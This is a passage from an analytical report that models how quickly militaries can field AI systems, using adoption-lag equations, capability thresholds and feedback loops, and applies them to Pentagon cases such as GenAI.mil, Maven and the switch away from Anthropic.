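Sevilla and colleagues found that upgrading only some components may not be enough to make a long AI training run worthwhile. When budgets are rising and developers must keep their original hardware, the longest sensible run is about nine months. If they can add better hardware along the way, the limit rises to 3.6 years. But if algorithms are also improving and developers must keep the original one, the limit falls to about ten months. By analogy, a military might replace its coding assistant every month and still lose time to a design it cannot revise.

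Waiting also carries the risk that AI progress won't speed up the process. If process speed stayed at one, a military that waited 2.8 years would finish in year 12.8 instead of year 10, and would go without the system in the meantime.

### AI that improves during the work

A project that always uses the latest AI has a process speed of $s(t)=e^{kt}$ and finishes at the time $T$ for which

$$\int_0^T e^{kt}\,dt = \frac{e^{kT}-1}{k} = W.$$

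Solving for $T$ gives the lag:

$$T = \frac{1}{k}\ln(1+kW).$$

When speed doubles every year, $k = \ln 2 \approx 0.693$, and ten years of process work takes 3.0 calendar years. The project completes about 1.4 years of work in the first year, 2.9 in the second and the remaining 5.7, more than half the total, in the third.

Taken literally, Nelson and Phelps's first model gives an even shorter lag. If $w$ depends on the AI available on the day of fielding, the lag solves $T = We^{-kT}$, which gives 2.2 years in this example. No project could achieve that, because the formula assumes all the work was done at the final speed, even though the earlier work had to be done with worse AI. The example illustrates Nelson and Phelps's own objection that the lag cannot respond at once.

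With continuous upgrades, a project that starts later never overtakes one that started earlier, because every project has the same speed on any given date. The table shows when ten years of process work ends under each assumption.

| Project starts | Ends, with the AI available at the start | Ends, with the latest AI throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 3.0 |
| Year 1 | Year 6 | Year 3.2 |
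| Year 2 | Year 4.5 | Year 3.5 |
| Year 3 | Year 4.25 | Year 3.9 |
| Year 4 | Year 4.6 | Year 4.5 |

An early start still isn't worth much. Starting three years sooner brings the system into service only 11 months sooner.

The logarithm in the formula also makes the lag insensitive to the amount of process work. If officials waive half of the ten years of work, they save five years without AI, but only ten months when process speed doubles yearly. Doubling the work to 20 years adds less than a year at that rate. Errors in $k$ matter more, though they change the lag less than proportionally. The lag is 4.3 years if speed doubles every two years and 1.9 years if it doubles every six months.

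The capability gap can stay the same even as the adoption lag falls. Suppose adoption and technical progress both start at their historical pace and double in speed every year. A system that would have taken ten years to adopt now takes three, but technology advances in those three years by as much as it used to in ten. The capability gap when the system enters service is therefore still ten years of progress at the historical pace. This holds for any growth rate that the two speeds share.

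That process speed doubles from one to two in the first year is a strong assumption. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* models AI research in a similar way. It estimates how long a stretch of work would take humans alone, then converts this into calendar time using a speed-up that grows between milestones. Applying this method to fielding requires knowing how large the speed-up is today and how fast it grows.

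The closest evidence concerns programming. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the coding speed-up from AI minus one, the part that AI adds, was doubling about every five months. The speed-up reported in surveys of Anthropic staff had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The forecasters thought that employees probably overestimate it, and programmers at an AI company are not typical of procurement staff.

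The result changes if only the speed added by AI grows. Suppose AI now makes fielding 10% faster, an invented figure, and this extra speed doubles every year. Process speed is then $1 + 0.1 \times 2^t$, and ten years of work takes 5.1 years instead of 3.0. If the extra speed doubles every five months, as the forecasters estimated for coding, the work takes 2.9 years. A modest speed-up today can therefore still lead to a short lag, but only if it doubles much more often than once a year.

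### The lag floor and the order of the steps

So far, all ten years of work speed up together. Now suppose that two of the ten are taken up by a step that AI can't shorten, however good it becomes. The other eight years of process work speed up as before.

If the fixed step comes last, the eight years of work take

$$\frac{1}{k}\ln(1+8k) = 2.7$$

calendar years, and the total is 4.7. If the fixed step comes first, process speed has reached four by the time the other work begins. That work then takes only 1.3 years, and the total is 3.3.

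The two orders contain the same steps, but their totals differ by almost a year and a half. If the fixed step comes first, AI improves during the wait and speeds up all the remaining work. If it comes last, people do the eight years of work with earlier, slower AI, and the improvement during the final two years doesn't help the project. With the fixed step halfway through the other work, the total is 4.2 years.

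Amdahl's law describes a related limit in computing, where the part of a computation that cannot run in parallel caps the overall speed-up. *How Amdahl's low restricts supercomputer applications and building ever bigger supercomputers* (2017) quotes Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument that this overhead alone would put an upper limit on throughput. In the example, a floor of two years out of ten means no AI can make fielding more than five times as fast. But in Amdahl's setting the processors don't improve while the program runs, so the order of the steps doesn't affect the total time.

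A planner can't always choose the order. A step that has to wait for a fixed date in the budget calendar might come first, but trials of finished equipment have to come near the end. Running the fixed step alongside the other work would help even more, reducing the total to 2.7 years.

The order matters even for a military that must commit to one generation of AI. If it completes the fixed step before choosing its tools, it does the other eight years of work at speed four and finishes in year 4. If it chooses its tools before the fixed step, the earliest it can finish is year 5.9, by waiting 2.5 years to choose. Tewari similarly advises firms to run pilots early and commit to full deployment late, though in his model a pilot is better than waiting only if the knowledge it builds is worth more than the pilot costs.

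A floor also makes waiting a little less attractive. Without one, the best wait in the ten-year example was 2.8 years. Heller found the same effect for space probes, which can't reach Alpha Centauri in less than 4.3 years even at the speed of light. This floor shortens his best wait only from 33.1 to 32.8 years, because it is small compared with the 100-year journey.

In the dispute over the size of the floor, the "slow diffusion" position described by Sarma and colleagues is that regulatory approval, liability, organizational change and infrastructure delay adoption at any level of capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, medical systems that diagnose as accurately as humans in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, clinical integration and physician training. This shows that a capable product can wait for years, but not that the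 wait is a floor, since better AI might help with the approval documents or the integration. Measured fielding times give some indication of which military steps are hard to speed up.

The floor makes up more of the lag for systems that become available later, and the order of the steps matters less. A system that appears in year 3 of the example has a lag of 2.8 years if the fixed step comes last and 2.2 years if it comes first.

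## Lags that change at a capability threshold

In a model where the lag falls smoothly, every improvement in AI speeds up fielding a little. In a threshold model, improvements barely shorten the lag until AI reaches a certain capability, and then the lag drops sharply. Forecasters can't use recent fielding times to predict when the drop will happen, because those times would look the same whether it was a year away or never coming.

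### Step and logistic forms

In the simplest version, process speed is a step function of capability $C$:

$$s(C) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } C < C^* \\ m & \text{if } C \ge C^* \end{cases}$$

Here $C^*$ is the threshold and $m$ is the speed-up. Offices are unlikely to change how they work in a single day, so a steep logistic curve is more realistic:

$$s(C) = 1 + \frac{m-1}{1+e^{-\kappa(C-C^*)}}.$$

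A larger $\kappa$ brings the curve closer to a step. Speed goes from 10% to 90% of its total increase over $4.4/\kappa$ points of capability. For example, if ECI rises by 14 points a year, a $\kappa$ of 0.31 spreads this increase over one year.

Most of the fall in the lag comes before $C^*$. If the maximum speed-up is tenfold, a project at $C^*$ runs at 5.5 times its original speed, so ten years of process work would take 1.8 years. The lag halves when speed doubles, which happens 11% of the way up the curve.

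Some models instead make adoption a logistic function of time. In a stress test of AI's effects on the economy in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, Chen (2026) assumes that the share of automatable tasks that firms automate follows an S-curve with a fixed midpoint date and a ceiling, set at 80% in one calculation. If AI improves at a constant rate, a curve in time and a curve in capability look the same. If AI progress stalls, adoption on Chen's curve keeps rising towards its ceiling, whereas process speed in a threshold model stops rising.

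### Less checking and whole jobs

One reason to expect a threshold is that AI saves little time while people have to check everything it does. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm's work as a fixed sequence of steps. If AI does a single step, a person checks the result. If it does several consecutive steps as a chain, the person checks only the last one. The AI completes the chain with a probability equal to the product of its success rates on the steps, and it tries again until it succeeds. With a checking time of $t$ and success rates $q_1, \dots, q_n$, the expected human time is

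$$\frac{t}{q_1 q_2 \cdots q_n}.$$

Suppose there are ten steps, each of which takes a person one day to do or half a day to check. The AI has the same success rate on every step. The table shows the arrangement that needs the least human time.

| Success rate per step | Best arrangement | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | People do every step | 10 days |
| 60% | Five chains of two steps | 6.9 days |
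| 80% | Two chains of five steps | 3.1 days |
| 90% | One chain of ten steps | 1.4 days |
| 99% | One chain of ten steps | 0.6 days |

In the example, AI saves no human time until its success rate passes 50%, but going from 60% to 90% cuts human time by about four fifths. Demirer and colleagues emphasize that the best arrangement changes abruptly as AI improves. Human time doesn't jump, though, because two arrangements take the same human time when one overtakes the other. At a success rate of 87%, for instance, two chains of five steps and one chain of ten both take two days. The model therefore supports a steep curve better than a sudden jump. A jump would need some further rigidity, such as an organization that redesigns its work only every few years.

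This model assumes that a person checks the end of every chain and always notices a failure. Removing that check is a separate decision. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) analyses a rule under which an automated verifier scores each AI answer, releases those that score high enough, and passes the task to a human expert after a set number of failed attempts. Accepting lower scores or allowing more attempts can reduce the share of tasks that reach an expert, but neither guarantees better answers. A military could relax such a rule before AI was reliable enough to justify it, and its adoption lag would still fall.

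A threshold could also appear when AI goes from doing part of a job to doing all of it, because some delays stay the same length as long as any human work remains. Suppose a programme waits ten months for an engineer's security clearance and then needs ten months of the engineer's work. If AI does 90% of that work, the total falls from 20 months to 11, since the programme still has to wait for the clearance. If AI does all of it, nearly the whole delay disappears, provided the AI system already has permission to work on the network.

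The order of the steps affects how much of a job AI does. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. The cheapest arrangement uses no AI when the two kinds alternate, but uses AI for both suitable steps when they are next to each other. A procurement process that requires human review after every technical step would break up chains of AI steps in the same way.

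Their data support this mechanism. In records of business processes and occupations, AI does a smaller share of the work where the steps suited to it are more scattered, even when the number of suitable steps is the same. But the data are a snapshot, so they can't show whether adoption jumps as AI improves.

### AI that integrates itself

The third possible cause is AI that needs no custom engineering. In the *From GPT-4 to AGI* chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that companies have to change their workflows and build infrastructure before they get much value from the models of the next few years. A "drop-in remote worker", an AI agent that joins a company as a new employee would, needs far less of this. Aschenbrenner thinks the integration work could plausibly take longer than the technical progress, in which case companies would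 still be integrating the earlier models when the drop-in worker arrived, and economic value would jump. He calls this a "sonic boom" effect, though he says only that the jump could be "somewhat discontinuous".

He lists three things that the models of 2024 lacked:

- onboarding, meaning the background that makes a new hire much more useful after a month than after five minutes;
- the ability to work on a problem for weeks or months, planning and correcting errors along the way;
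- the ability to use a computer as people do, including calls, email and ordinary office software.

By late 2026, AI has advanced furthest on long tasks, if the reported time horizon of several days is right. Computer use lags well behind, according to METR's figures, and Sarma and colleagues still describe AI that learns on the job as a future development.

The argument depends on early integration being slow. If integrating today's model takes $I_1$ years, and a drop-in worker arrives after $T$ years and takes $I_2$ to integrate, the drop-in worker enters service first when

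$$T + I_2 < I_1.$$

Suppose $I_1$ is four years, $T$ is two years and $I_2$ is six months. The organization gets nothing for two and a half years and then gets the better system. If $I_1$ is only six months, the organization uses a series of intermediate models first, and the jump in capability is much smaller. So if the Pentagon met its 30-day target for adopting new models, and its offices actually used them, Aschenbrenner's effect would be weaker there.

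Militaries might also take longer to authorize a drop-in AI worker than the models it replaces. Even human employees need a clearance before they can use classified systems. An AI agent with access to a unit's email, files and planning software would probably alarm security officials more than a chatbot would, because it could do more damage.

### Approval and accountability

The most serious objection to a capability threshold is that some delays don't depend on how good the tool is. An official who authorizes a system accepts responsibility for it, and a commander answers for what it does. Better AI can write the safety case, but it can't take over their responsibility. Sarma and colleagues describe a "slow diffusion" position that applies this argument to adoption generally, and even Aschenbrenner concedes that regulation or social choices could easily slow adoption in fields such as medicine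 and law.

Supporters of a threshold can reply that approvals take time mostly because evidence is scarce and staff are few. An official with a complete test record might sign in a day. This is probably true of many approvals, but it doesn't remove the need for someone to decide that AI-produced evidence is good enough. If the speed-up needs both the capability and permission to use it, the threshold date is

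$$T = \max(T_{\text{capability}}, T_{\text{permission}}).$$

A forecast based on AI progress alone gives only the earliest possible date for adoption. Permission might come soon after a persuasive demonstration, or only after a war has begun.

The threshold model is hard to test before AI reaches the threshold, so any current estimate of $C^*$ is a guess. Sarma and colleagues write that the dispute over adoption speed may be hard to resolve gradually, because today's productivity figures may be a poor guide to much more capable systems. They call for theories of which capability thresholds would overcome organizational and regulatory friction.

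Programming may hint at what crossing a threshold looks like. In a randomized trial by METR, reported by Sarma and colleagues, experienced developers worked 19% more slowly with early-2025 AI tools. In 2026, Anthropic staff reported a fourfold speed-up. The two results aren't directly comparable, because self-reports can mislead. The developers in the trial, for example, believed that AI had made them 20% faster. The change is still large enough to suggest that tools can go from a hindrance to a major help within a year or two. An exponential rise would fit this change as well as a steep logistic curve would.

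### When the date matters more than the speed-up

Suppose, as an illustration, that a system needs ten years of process work and that process speed rises tenfold after two years. The first two years complete two years of work. The remaining eight take 0.8 years, so the lag is 2.8 years. In general, if the threshold comes $T$ years into a project and multiplies speed by $m$,

$$L = T + \frac{W-T}{m} = \frac{W}{m} + T\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right).$$

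This holds as long as the threshold comes before the project would have finished anyway. With a tenfold speed-up, each year's delay of the threshold adds 0.9 years to the lag:

| Threshold arrives after | Lag with threefold speed-up | Lag with tenfold speed-up | Lag with hundredfold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 3.3 years | 1.0 years | 0.1 years |
| 2 years | 4.7 years | 2.8 years | 2.1 years |
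| 5 years | 6.7 years | 5.5 years | 5.1 years |
| 10 years | 10.0 years | 10.0 years | 10.0 years |

Once the speed-up is tenfold, making it ten times larger shortens the lag by at most about eleven months, while moving the threshold from year 2 to year 5 lengthens it by 2.7 years. The steepness of the rise matters even less. If speed follows a logistic curve over time, centred on year 2, and takes one year to climb from 10% to 90% of its total rise, the lag is still 2.8 years. If that climb takes four years, the lag is 2.5 years.

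A forecaster should spend the most effort on estimating when AI will reach the threshold, which is also the hardest part. Suppose the threshold is a 50% time horizon of one work year, and today's horizon is one work week. Reaching the threshold would take about 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at one doubling every 3.6 months and 40 months at one every seven months. The choice between these two published growth rates therefore changes the lag by about 20 months. Uncertainty about whether a work year is the right threshold would add to that range.

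A single estimate of the lag can also leave out the possibility that the threshold is never reached. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it is reached in two years and a 20% chance that it never is, in which case the lag is ten years. The median lag is then 2.8 years, but the mean is 4.2. A planner who prepares only for the median would be unprepared for the ten-year lag.

As with a smooth rise in speed, approvals that AI can't shorten add more to the lag when they come at the end. If they make up two of the ten years, the lag is still 2.8 years when they come first, but 4.6 years when they come last.

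### Programmes that finish together

A threshold makes programmes that started at different times finish at almost the same time. Suppose that a military starts one programme a year, from year 0 to year 9, and each needs ten years of process work. Without a threshold, they finish one a year from year 10 to year 19. If process speed rises tenfold in year 10, the programme that started in year $i$ has $i$ years of work left and finishes at

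$$10 + \frac{i}{10}.$$

All ten enter service between year 10 and year 10.9, about five weeks apart. Their lags range from ten years for the oldest to 1.9 years for the newest.

Bunching could turn a small difference in rivals' access to AI into a severe but short-lived military imbalance. If a rival has the same ten programmes but reaches the threshold a year later, it has one new system in service in year 10.9, while the first military has ten. The rival has all ten by year 11.8, but the leader might be tempted to act before then.

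The calculation assumes that ten programmes can speed up at once without delaying one another. They would probably compete for the same test ranges, trainers and operational units. If units can absorb only one new system every six months, the tenth enters service in year 14.5, more than three and a half years later than the formula gives. AI might help with planning and simulated training, but a ship's crew still has to learn the equipment. Bunching is therefore more plausible for software updates than for ten new weapons that the same people have to operate.

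### Followers that lose touch with the frontier

A threshold can also separate militaries that keep up with the frontier from those that fall ever further behind. The economists Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, obtained this result by changing Nelson and Phelps's catch-up equation. In the original, a follower's growth rate rises without limit as it falls further behind. In their logistic version, its technology grows at

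$$\frac{1}{F}\frac{dF}{dt} = g + c\left(1-\frac{F}{A}\right),$$

where $c$ is the catch-up coefficient, as before, and $g$ is growth from the follower's own innovation, which also rises with education. However far behind the follower is, the frontier can add no more than $c$ to its growth, perhaps because very distant technologies are harder to adopt.

If the frontier grows at rate $\lambda$, the follower keeps up only when $g+c>\lambda$. Its technology then settles at a fraction $(g+c-\lambda)/c$ of the frontier. If $g+c<\lambda$, the ratio of its technology to the frontier falls towards zero.

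This version is much more pessimistic than Nelson and Phelps's for a military facing very fast progress. Suppose, for illustration, that $c$ is one third per year and the military does no innovation of its own. If the frontier grows at 5% a year, fielded technology settles at 85% of the frontier. If the frontier grows 30 times as fast, the military's lag eventually lengthens by about nine months every year. With the same numbers, Nelson and Phelps's equation gave a lag of only 1.1 years. The military could keep up at that pace only if AI multiplied its catch-up coefficient by at least 4.5.

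The evidence for the logistic form comes from national productivity. In a draft of the chapter, Benhabib and Spiegel (2002) fitted an equation that includes both forms as special cases to data from 84 countries between 1960 and 1995, and the results favoured the logistic form. They estimated that a country's adults needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 for its productivity to grow faster than that of the United States. Of the 27 countries below that level, 22 grew more slowly over the next 35 years. By 1995 the threshold had risen to 1.95 years, because a better-educated United States was innovating faster, and only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below it.

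This is suggestive, but Benhabib and Spiegel note that the count of 22 out of 27 is not a formal test. They estimated the threshold from the same countries' growth, and other versions of their equation put the 1960 threshold anywhere from 1.29 to 2.75 years. Botswana and Indonesia started below the threshold but grew much faster than the United States. *Multinational enterprises, technology diffusion, and host country productivity growth* (Xu, 2000) offers some separate support. It used data on 40 countries and found that technology transfer by US multinationals raised productivity growth in developed countries but not in less developed ones. Xu concluded that a country needs a minimum level of human capital to benefit.

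Schooling thresholds give some reason to doubt that falling further behind automatically makes catching up faster. They also suggest that the minimum capacity needed to keep up rises as the leader speeds up, so a military with enough capacity to adopt new technology in 2020 might not have enough in 2030. They can't be used to set a numerical threshold for armed forces.

### When waiting is worthwhile

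Expecting a threshold can lengthen the lag, because it gives buyers a reason to wait. In the ten-year example, a programme that starts now finishes after 2.8 years, while one that starts when the threshold arrives finishes after 3.0. Two years of early work bring the system into service only ten weeks sooner. If that work is expensive or fixes the design too early, a buyer might sensibly put it off. But if the threshold never comes, waiting for it delays the system by the full two years.

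Real-options theory studies this kind of choice. It treats the ability to invest later as something valuable, which a buyer gives up by committing now. Tewari applies the theory to companies adopting AI, in a model with two dates. A company can deploy AI now and pay a cost it can't recover, run a cheaper pilot, or wait. If it runs a pilot or waits, it sees how far AI has advanced before deciding whether to deploy. Faster expected progress favours waiting over immediate deployment when

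$$k_0\,p > \rho\,(k_0+d).$$

Here $k_0$ is the company's present ability to use AI, $d$ is what it would learn by deploying, $p$ is the probability that deploying later will be profitable, and $\rho$ is again the share of later AI progress that an installed system captures. Tewari's illustrative values are 0.8 for $k_0$ and 0.2 for $d$. With these values and $p = 1$, faster progress favours waiting whenever the installed system captures less than 80% of that progress.

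His numerical example shows how faster progress can make AI more attractive and still delay its deployment. When the installed system captures 20% of later progress and the company expects AI to reach 1.8 times its present level, immediate deployment is worth −0.10, waiting 0.01 and a pilot 0.12. If the company instead expects 2.4 times the present level, the values are 0.02, 0.16 and 0.73. Immediate deployment is now profitable, but it trails both alternatives by more than before. More uncertainty about future AI also raises the value of waiting and of pilots, because the company can decline to deploy if progress falls short, but it doesn't change the value of immediate deployment.

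These results assume that the company cares only about average returns, can pay for any option, and has no competitors. A continuous-time version of the model also requires the value of the AI frontier to grow more slowly than the company's discount rate. Tewari's example uses 2.5% annual growth and a 10% annual discount rate. If the value grew faster than the discount rate, a buyer in that version would always gain by waiting longer, which suggests that the model does not suit very rapid progress.

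A military has to account for competitors. Tewari suggests a simple way to do this by subtracting a cost of delay from the values of waiting and piloting. In his example with slower expected progress, immediate deployment becomes the best choice once that cost exceeds about 0.11 for waiting and 0.22 for a pilot. Both thresholds are small compared with the 0.8 that the system earns in its first period, and a military that fears an attack during the wait could easily put the cost above them.

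The other assumptions change too. Losing a war may be irreversible, so average returns are a poor guide, although fear of disaster can also argue against fielding an unreliable weapon. In peacetime a weapon may have little immediate value beyond deterrence, so a side loses less by waiting, but a rival can attack because the other side is waiting. Tewari leaves such interactions for future work. If both sides expect the same threshold, both might wait and lose little, but only while each is confident that the other isn't secretly fielding something.

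## Fielded AI that speeds up later fielding

In the models so far, process speed depends on the best AI available. In a bootstrapping model, it depends on the AI that a military already uses, so a better frontier model does nothing for process speed until the military fields it:

$$s(t) = \phi(F(t)).$$

Here $F$ is fielded capability and $\phi$ is an increasing function. Each AI system that enters service can shorten the lag of the next one, but this feedback loop has to start from whatever the offices have today.

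*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) includes a US official's comparison of frontier and fielded AI. The official said that work that takes four hours on government systems takes 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The government's AI portal could not work inside the official's inbox, and other software could not call its models. This is one person's estimate, but the frontier is the same in both places, so it can't explain the twelvefold difference.

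The same problem applies to Davidson's call to automate procurement, since the automation would have to get through procurement first.

### Where fielded AI could save time

Software integration is probably the most promising place for a loop to start. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that many technology companies now leave most of their software development to AI agents supervised by engineers. Such agents could write and test Maven's code, which would speed up later additions. Neither the government nor its contractors have confirmed using agents this way. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, praised Claude's coding in March 2026, so the department has at least considered doing so.

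AI may save little time in contracting, even though the work is easy for it. The Pentagon is piloting AI that drafts routine contract language, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, estimates that about 90% of contract terms are standard. He says flexible contracting authority and online marketplaces, not AI, have cut the time to choose a vendor from months to days. Security authorization can still take 18 months, and faster drafting won't speed up fielding if the drafting happens during that period.

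Testing could slow the loop. Steckler argues that validating autonomous systems depends as much on the pace of human evaluators as on technical progress. In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its operational testing office, by roughly half according to Kane and Chaudhry and by nearly three quarters according to Steckler. AI could generate test cases and analyse results for the remaining testers. But the AI that supports fielding needs testing too, and it changes every few months. A new generation of AI can therefore raise process speed $s$ while adding to the process work $W$ of later systems.

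Training speeds up partly because people carry their experience from one model to the next. One official told Vincent that staff must run their work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to make them learn. Someone who has learned to catch one model's mistakes should need less training on its successor. Such experience shortens training less for physical equipment. Army operators of higher-end drones go through at least a year of schooling, according to Steckler, and much of that is practice.

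The clearest time savings so far come from platforms that can add new models without starting a new programme. The Pentagon's generative AI portal, GenAI.mil, launched 54 days after the order to build it. On 19 May 2026, Google released its Gemini 3.5 Flash model to consumers and the Pentagon on the same day. Both facts come from *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), a Center for a New American Security essay by Joshua Marcuse, who works for Google's public-sector business. He counts 1.7 million active users, who have built 100,000 AI agents. But Vincent's official complained that they could not build agents on government systems, so access may be uneven, or the agents may be much simpler than commercial ones.

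Unlike a coding agent, a platform saves time by letting the next model reuse the approvals, network connections and user accounts of the last one, which lowers $W$ without raising $s$. An app store with no AI in it would have the same effect, so a shrinking lag on such a platform is weak evidence that AI is speeding up its own adoption.

### A sequence of generations

Suppose the first generation of support AI takes four years to field, and each fielded generation cuts the next one's lag by 30% until the lag reaches a floor of half a year. Work on each generation starts when the previous one enters service.

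| Generation | Lag | Enters service |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 years | Year 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.8 years | Year 6.8 |
| 3 | 2.0 years | Year 8.8 |
| 4 | 1.4 years | Year 10.1 |
| 5 | 1.0 year | Year 11.1 |
| 6 | 0.7 years | Year 11.8 |
| 7 | 0.5 years (floor) | Year 12.3 |

Without the floor, $n$ generations would take

$$4 \times \frac{1-0.7^n}{1-0.7}$$

years. This sum approaches 13.3 years as $n$ grows, so the formula would have the military field infinitely many generations before then. That is an artefact of letting the lag shrink towards zero. With the floor, six generations and 11.8 years pass before the floor binds, and afterwards the military fields two generations a year.

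Six generations at a constant four years each would take 24 years, so the loop saves about 12 years, mostly in the later generations. The first two generations take more than half of the 11.8 years. Only three systems would enter service in the first ten years, which is very little data for estimating the 30%.

If each generation cuts the next lag by only 10%, the lag takes 20 generations and 35 years to reach its floor, compared with three generations and seven years if each cuts it by half. There seems to be no published figure for this percentage for any military.

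The strict sequence is also a simplification. A real military would start on the third generation before the second was in service. Systems would then arrive more often, but each would benefit less from the one before it.

### Late tools on a ten-year project

The ten-year project from the earlier examples shows how late support tools affect a single system. If process speed doubles yearly from the start, ten years of process work takes 3.0 years. Now suppose that the military fields its support tools only after three years, and that speed starts doubling then. The first three years complete three years of work, and the other seven take

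$$\frac{1}{k}\ln(1+7k) = 2.5$$

years, with $k = \ln 2$. The total is 5.5 years. The table gives the total for other delays.

| Support tools enter service after | Project ends after |
|---|---|
| 0 days | 3.0 years |
| 30 days | 3.1 years |
| 1 year | 3.9 years |
| 3 years | 5.5 years |
| 5 years | 7.2 years |
| Never | 10.0 years |

Each year of delay to the tools sets the project back by somewhat less than a year. If the military met its 30-day target for new frontier models, and the target covered the offices that do process work, bootstrapping would hardly differ from a model in which speed depends on the frontier.

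The 5.5-year result assumes that the military always stays three years behind, so the tools barely help when they first arrive. If it instead fields the best AI available in year 3 and keeps it up to date, speed jumps from one to eight and the project ends after 3.7 years. How much late tools delay the project thus depends mostly on whether a military can skip the versions it missed. It can easily skip old models, but it still has to clean up its data and teach people to use AI.

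Contractors can use frontier AI from the first day. If they do the first five years of the work with the latest AI and government offices do the last five with tools that arrive in year 3, the project still takes 5.0 years. The contractors' use of frontier AI saves only about seven months, while giving government offices the same AI from the start would save two and a half years.

### When the loop stalls

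A loop needs process speed to keep rising. Let $v$ be the date when the system now entering service first became available, so that the lag is $t-v$. If every system needs the same amount of process work, then

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = \frac{s(t)}{s(v)}.$$

If offices work three times as fast today as they did when that system became available, $v$ advances three years per calendar year, and the lag falls by two years per year. Once speed stops rising, as it does after a one-time improvement in the offices' tools, the ratio of current to earlier speed returns to one within the length of one lag, and the lag stops falling.

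The capability gap is harder to close. With $r$ again the pace of technical progress, the gap narrows only while

$$\frac{s(t)}{s(v)} > \frac{r(t)}{r(v)}.$$

Since the system became available, process speed must have grown by a larger factor than the pace of progress. Unlike the condition for a fixed pace, this one also applies while progress is accelerating.

Whether the military eventually catches up depends on how far fielded AI can keep speeding up later fielding. In Benhabib and Spiegel's logistic catch-up model, the frontier can add no more than the catch-up coefficient $c$ to a follower's growth rate. This feedback makes $c$ rise with fielded technology. Suppose fielded technology starts at half the frontier level, the frontier grows at a continuous rate of 50% a year, and the military does not innovate itself. Let $c$ start at one third per year and rise with the square root of fielded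 technology.

If $c$ can rise without limit, fielded technology falls to 23% of the frontier after about four years, then recovers to half of the frontier after seven. If $c$ can't rise above 0.45, $c$ stays below the frontier's growth rate, so the ratio of fielded to frontier technology falls towards zero, eventually halving every 14 years, even though the military keeps fielding better AI. With a ceiling of 0.6, fielded technology grows as fast as the frontier, but at only a sixth of its level.

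The three cases are identical for nearly two and a half years, so the record of a military that is falling behind wouldn't yet show whether it will recover or decline permanently. Unlimited growth in $c$ is the least realistic case, because any step that AI can't shorten limits how fast a military can catch up. Whether that limit is above or below frontier growth matters more, and a limit that starts above could end up below if frontier progress speeds up.

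### Why early adopters gain

A military's lead in time compounds if it fields the first generation faster, but not if it only starts earlier. If two militaries follow the six-generation sequence and one starts a year before the other, it stays one year ahead. Its lead in generations still grows, because a year covers less than one generation at the beginning and two once both have reached the floor.

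If a military fields its first generation in two years instead of four, every later lag also starts from a lower level. Its lag reaches the floor after 5.1 years rather than 11.8, so fielding the first system two years earlier means reaching the floor almost seven years earlier.

This is an argument for spending effort on the first useful support tools even if they are mediocre. The argument is weaker if followers can skip generations or copy the leader's test methods and contracts. It assumes that an early adopter doesn't get stuck with its early choices.

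### What could break the loop

A deadly accident could make officials stop fielding AI or operators stop using it. A US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed about 120 children, and its cause is still disputed. According to Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*, Bloomberg reported that staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven's AI. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, rejects that account. Kane and Chaudhry think the evidence points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases.

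The strike hasn't stopped Maven's expansion. Palantir says it responded by adding AI agents to check a step of the process that the company doesn't manage, so in this case an accident led to more AI. Loss of trust may slow adoption in less visible ways. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, the captain of a US warship postponed an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat, a defence official told Steckler. If many commanders do the same, new systems won't speed up later fielding.

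A military can also lose a supplier. On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to stop using Anthropic's products, after the company refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In mid-March, Stanley said that just starting the transition would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). The Pentagon told the BBC on 5 October, more than seven months after the order, that it had stopped using the products.

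People disagree about how smoothly the change went. Michael told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago". But MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which republishes the BBC's report, cites several people who said Claude was still in wide use, including through Maven, a week before the October statement. Different services may have switched at different times. The Marine Corps had ruled out Claude for its own use of Maven by 20 March, according to Janes' *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*. Sankar says the change didn't disrupt operations, but he is selling a platform whose main attraction is that customers can swap models. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told the BBC that the delay shows these models are "not just plug and play".

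The delay from losing a supplier depends on what replaces it. Suppose the military loses the AI tools in the ten-year project, which arrived in year 3, for seven months in year 4, and process speed drops back to one. If the replacement is as good as the AI the military would otherwise have had by then, the project finishes only seven weeks late. If the military has to resume at the speed it had before the interruption, the project finishes six months late. Having several approved suppliers therefore protects the feedback loop much better than having one. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake.

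Old systems can also block the loop. The Army paired its Apache helicopters with Shadow drones from 2014 until 2025, even though the drones were becoming obsolete and some units left them behind on deployment. Steckler, who served in one of the squadrons involved, blames a culture that rewards persistence and gives junior leaders few ways to report failure. An early AI tool could stay in use just as long. CNAS warns about proprietary data formats that tie the government to one vendor. Replacing the language model inside a platform doesn't solve this problem if all the data and workflows belong to the platform.

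### Maven as a candidate case

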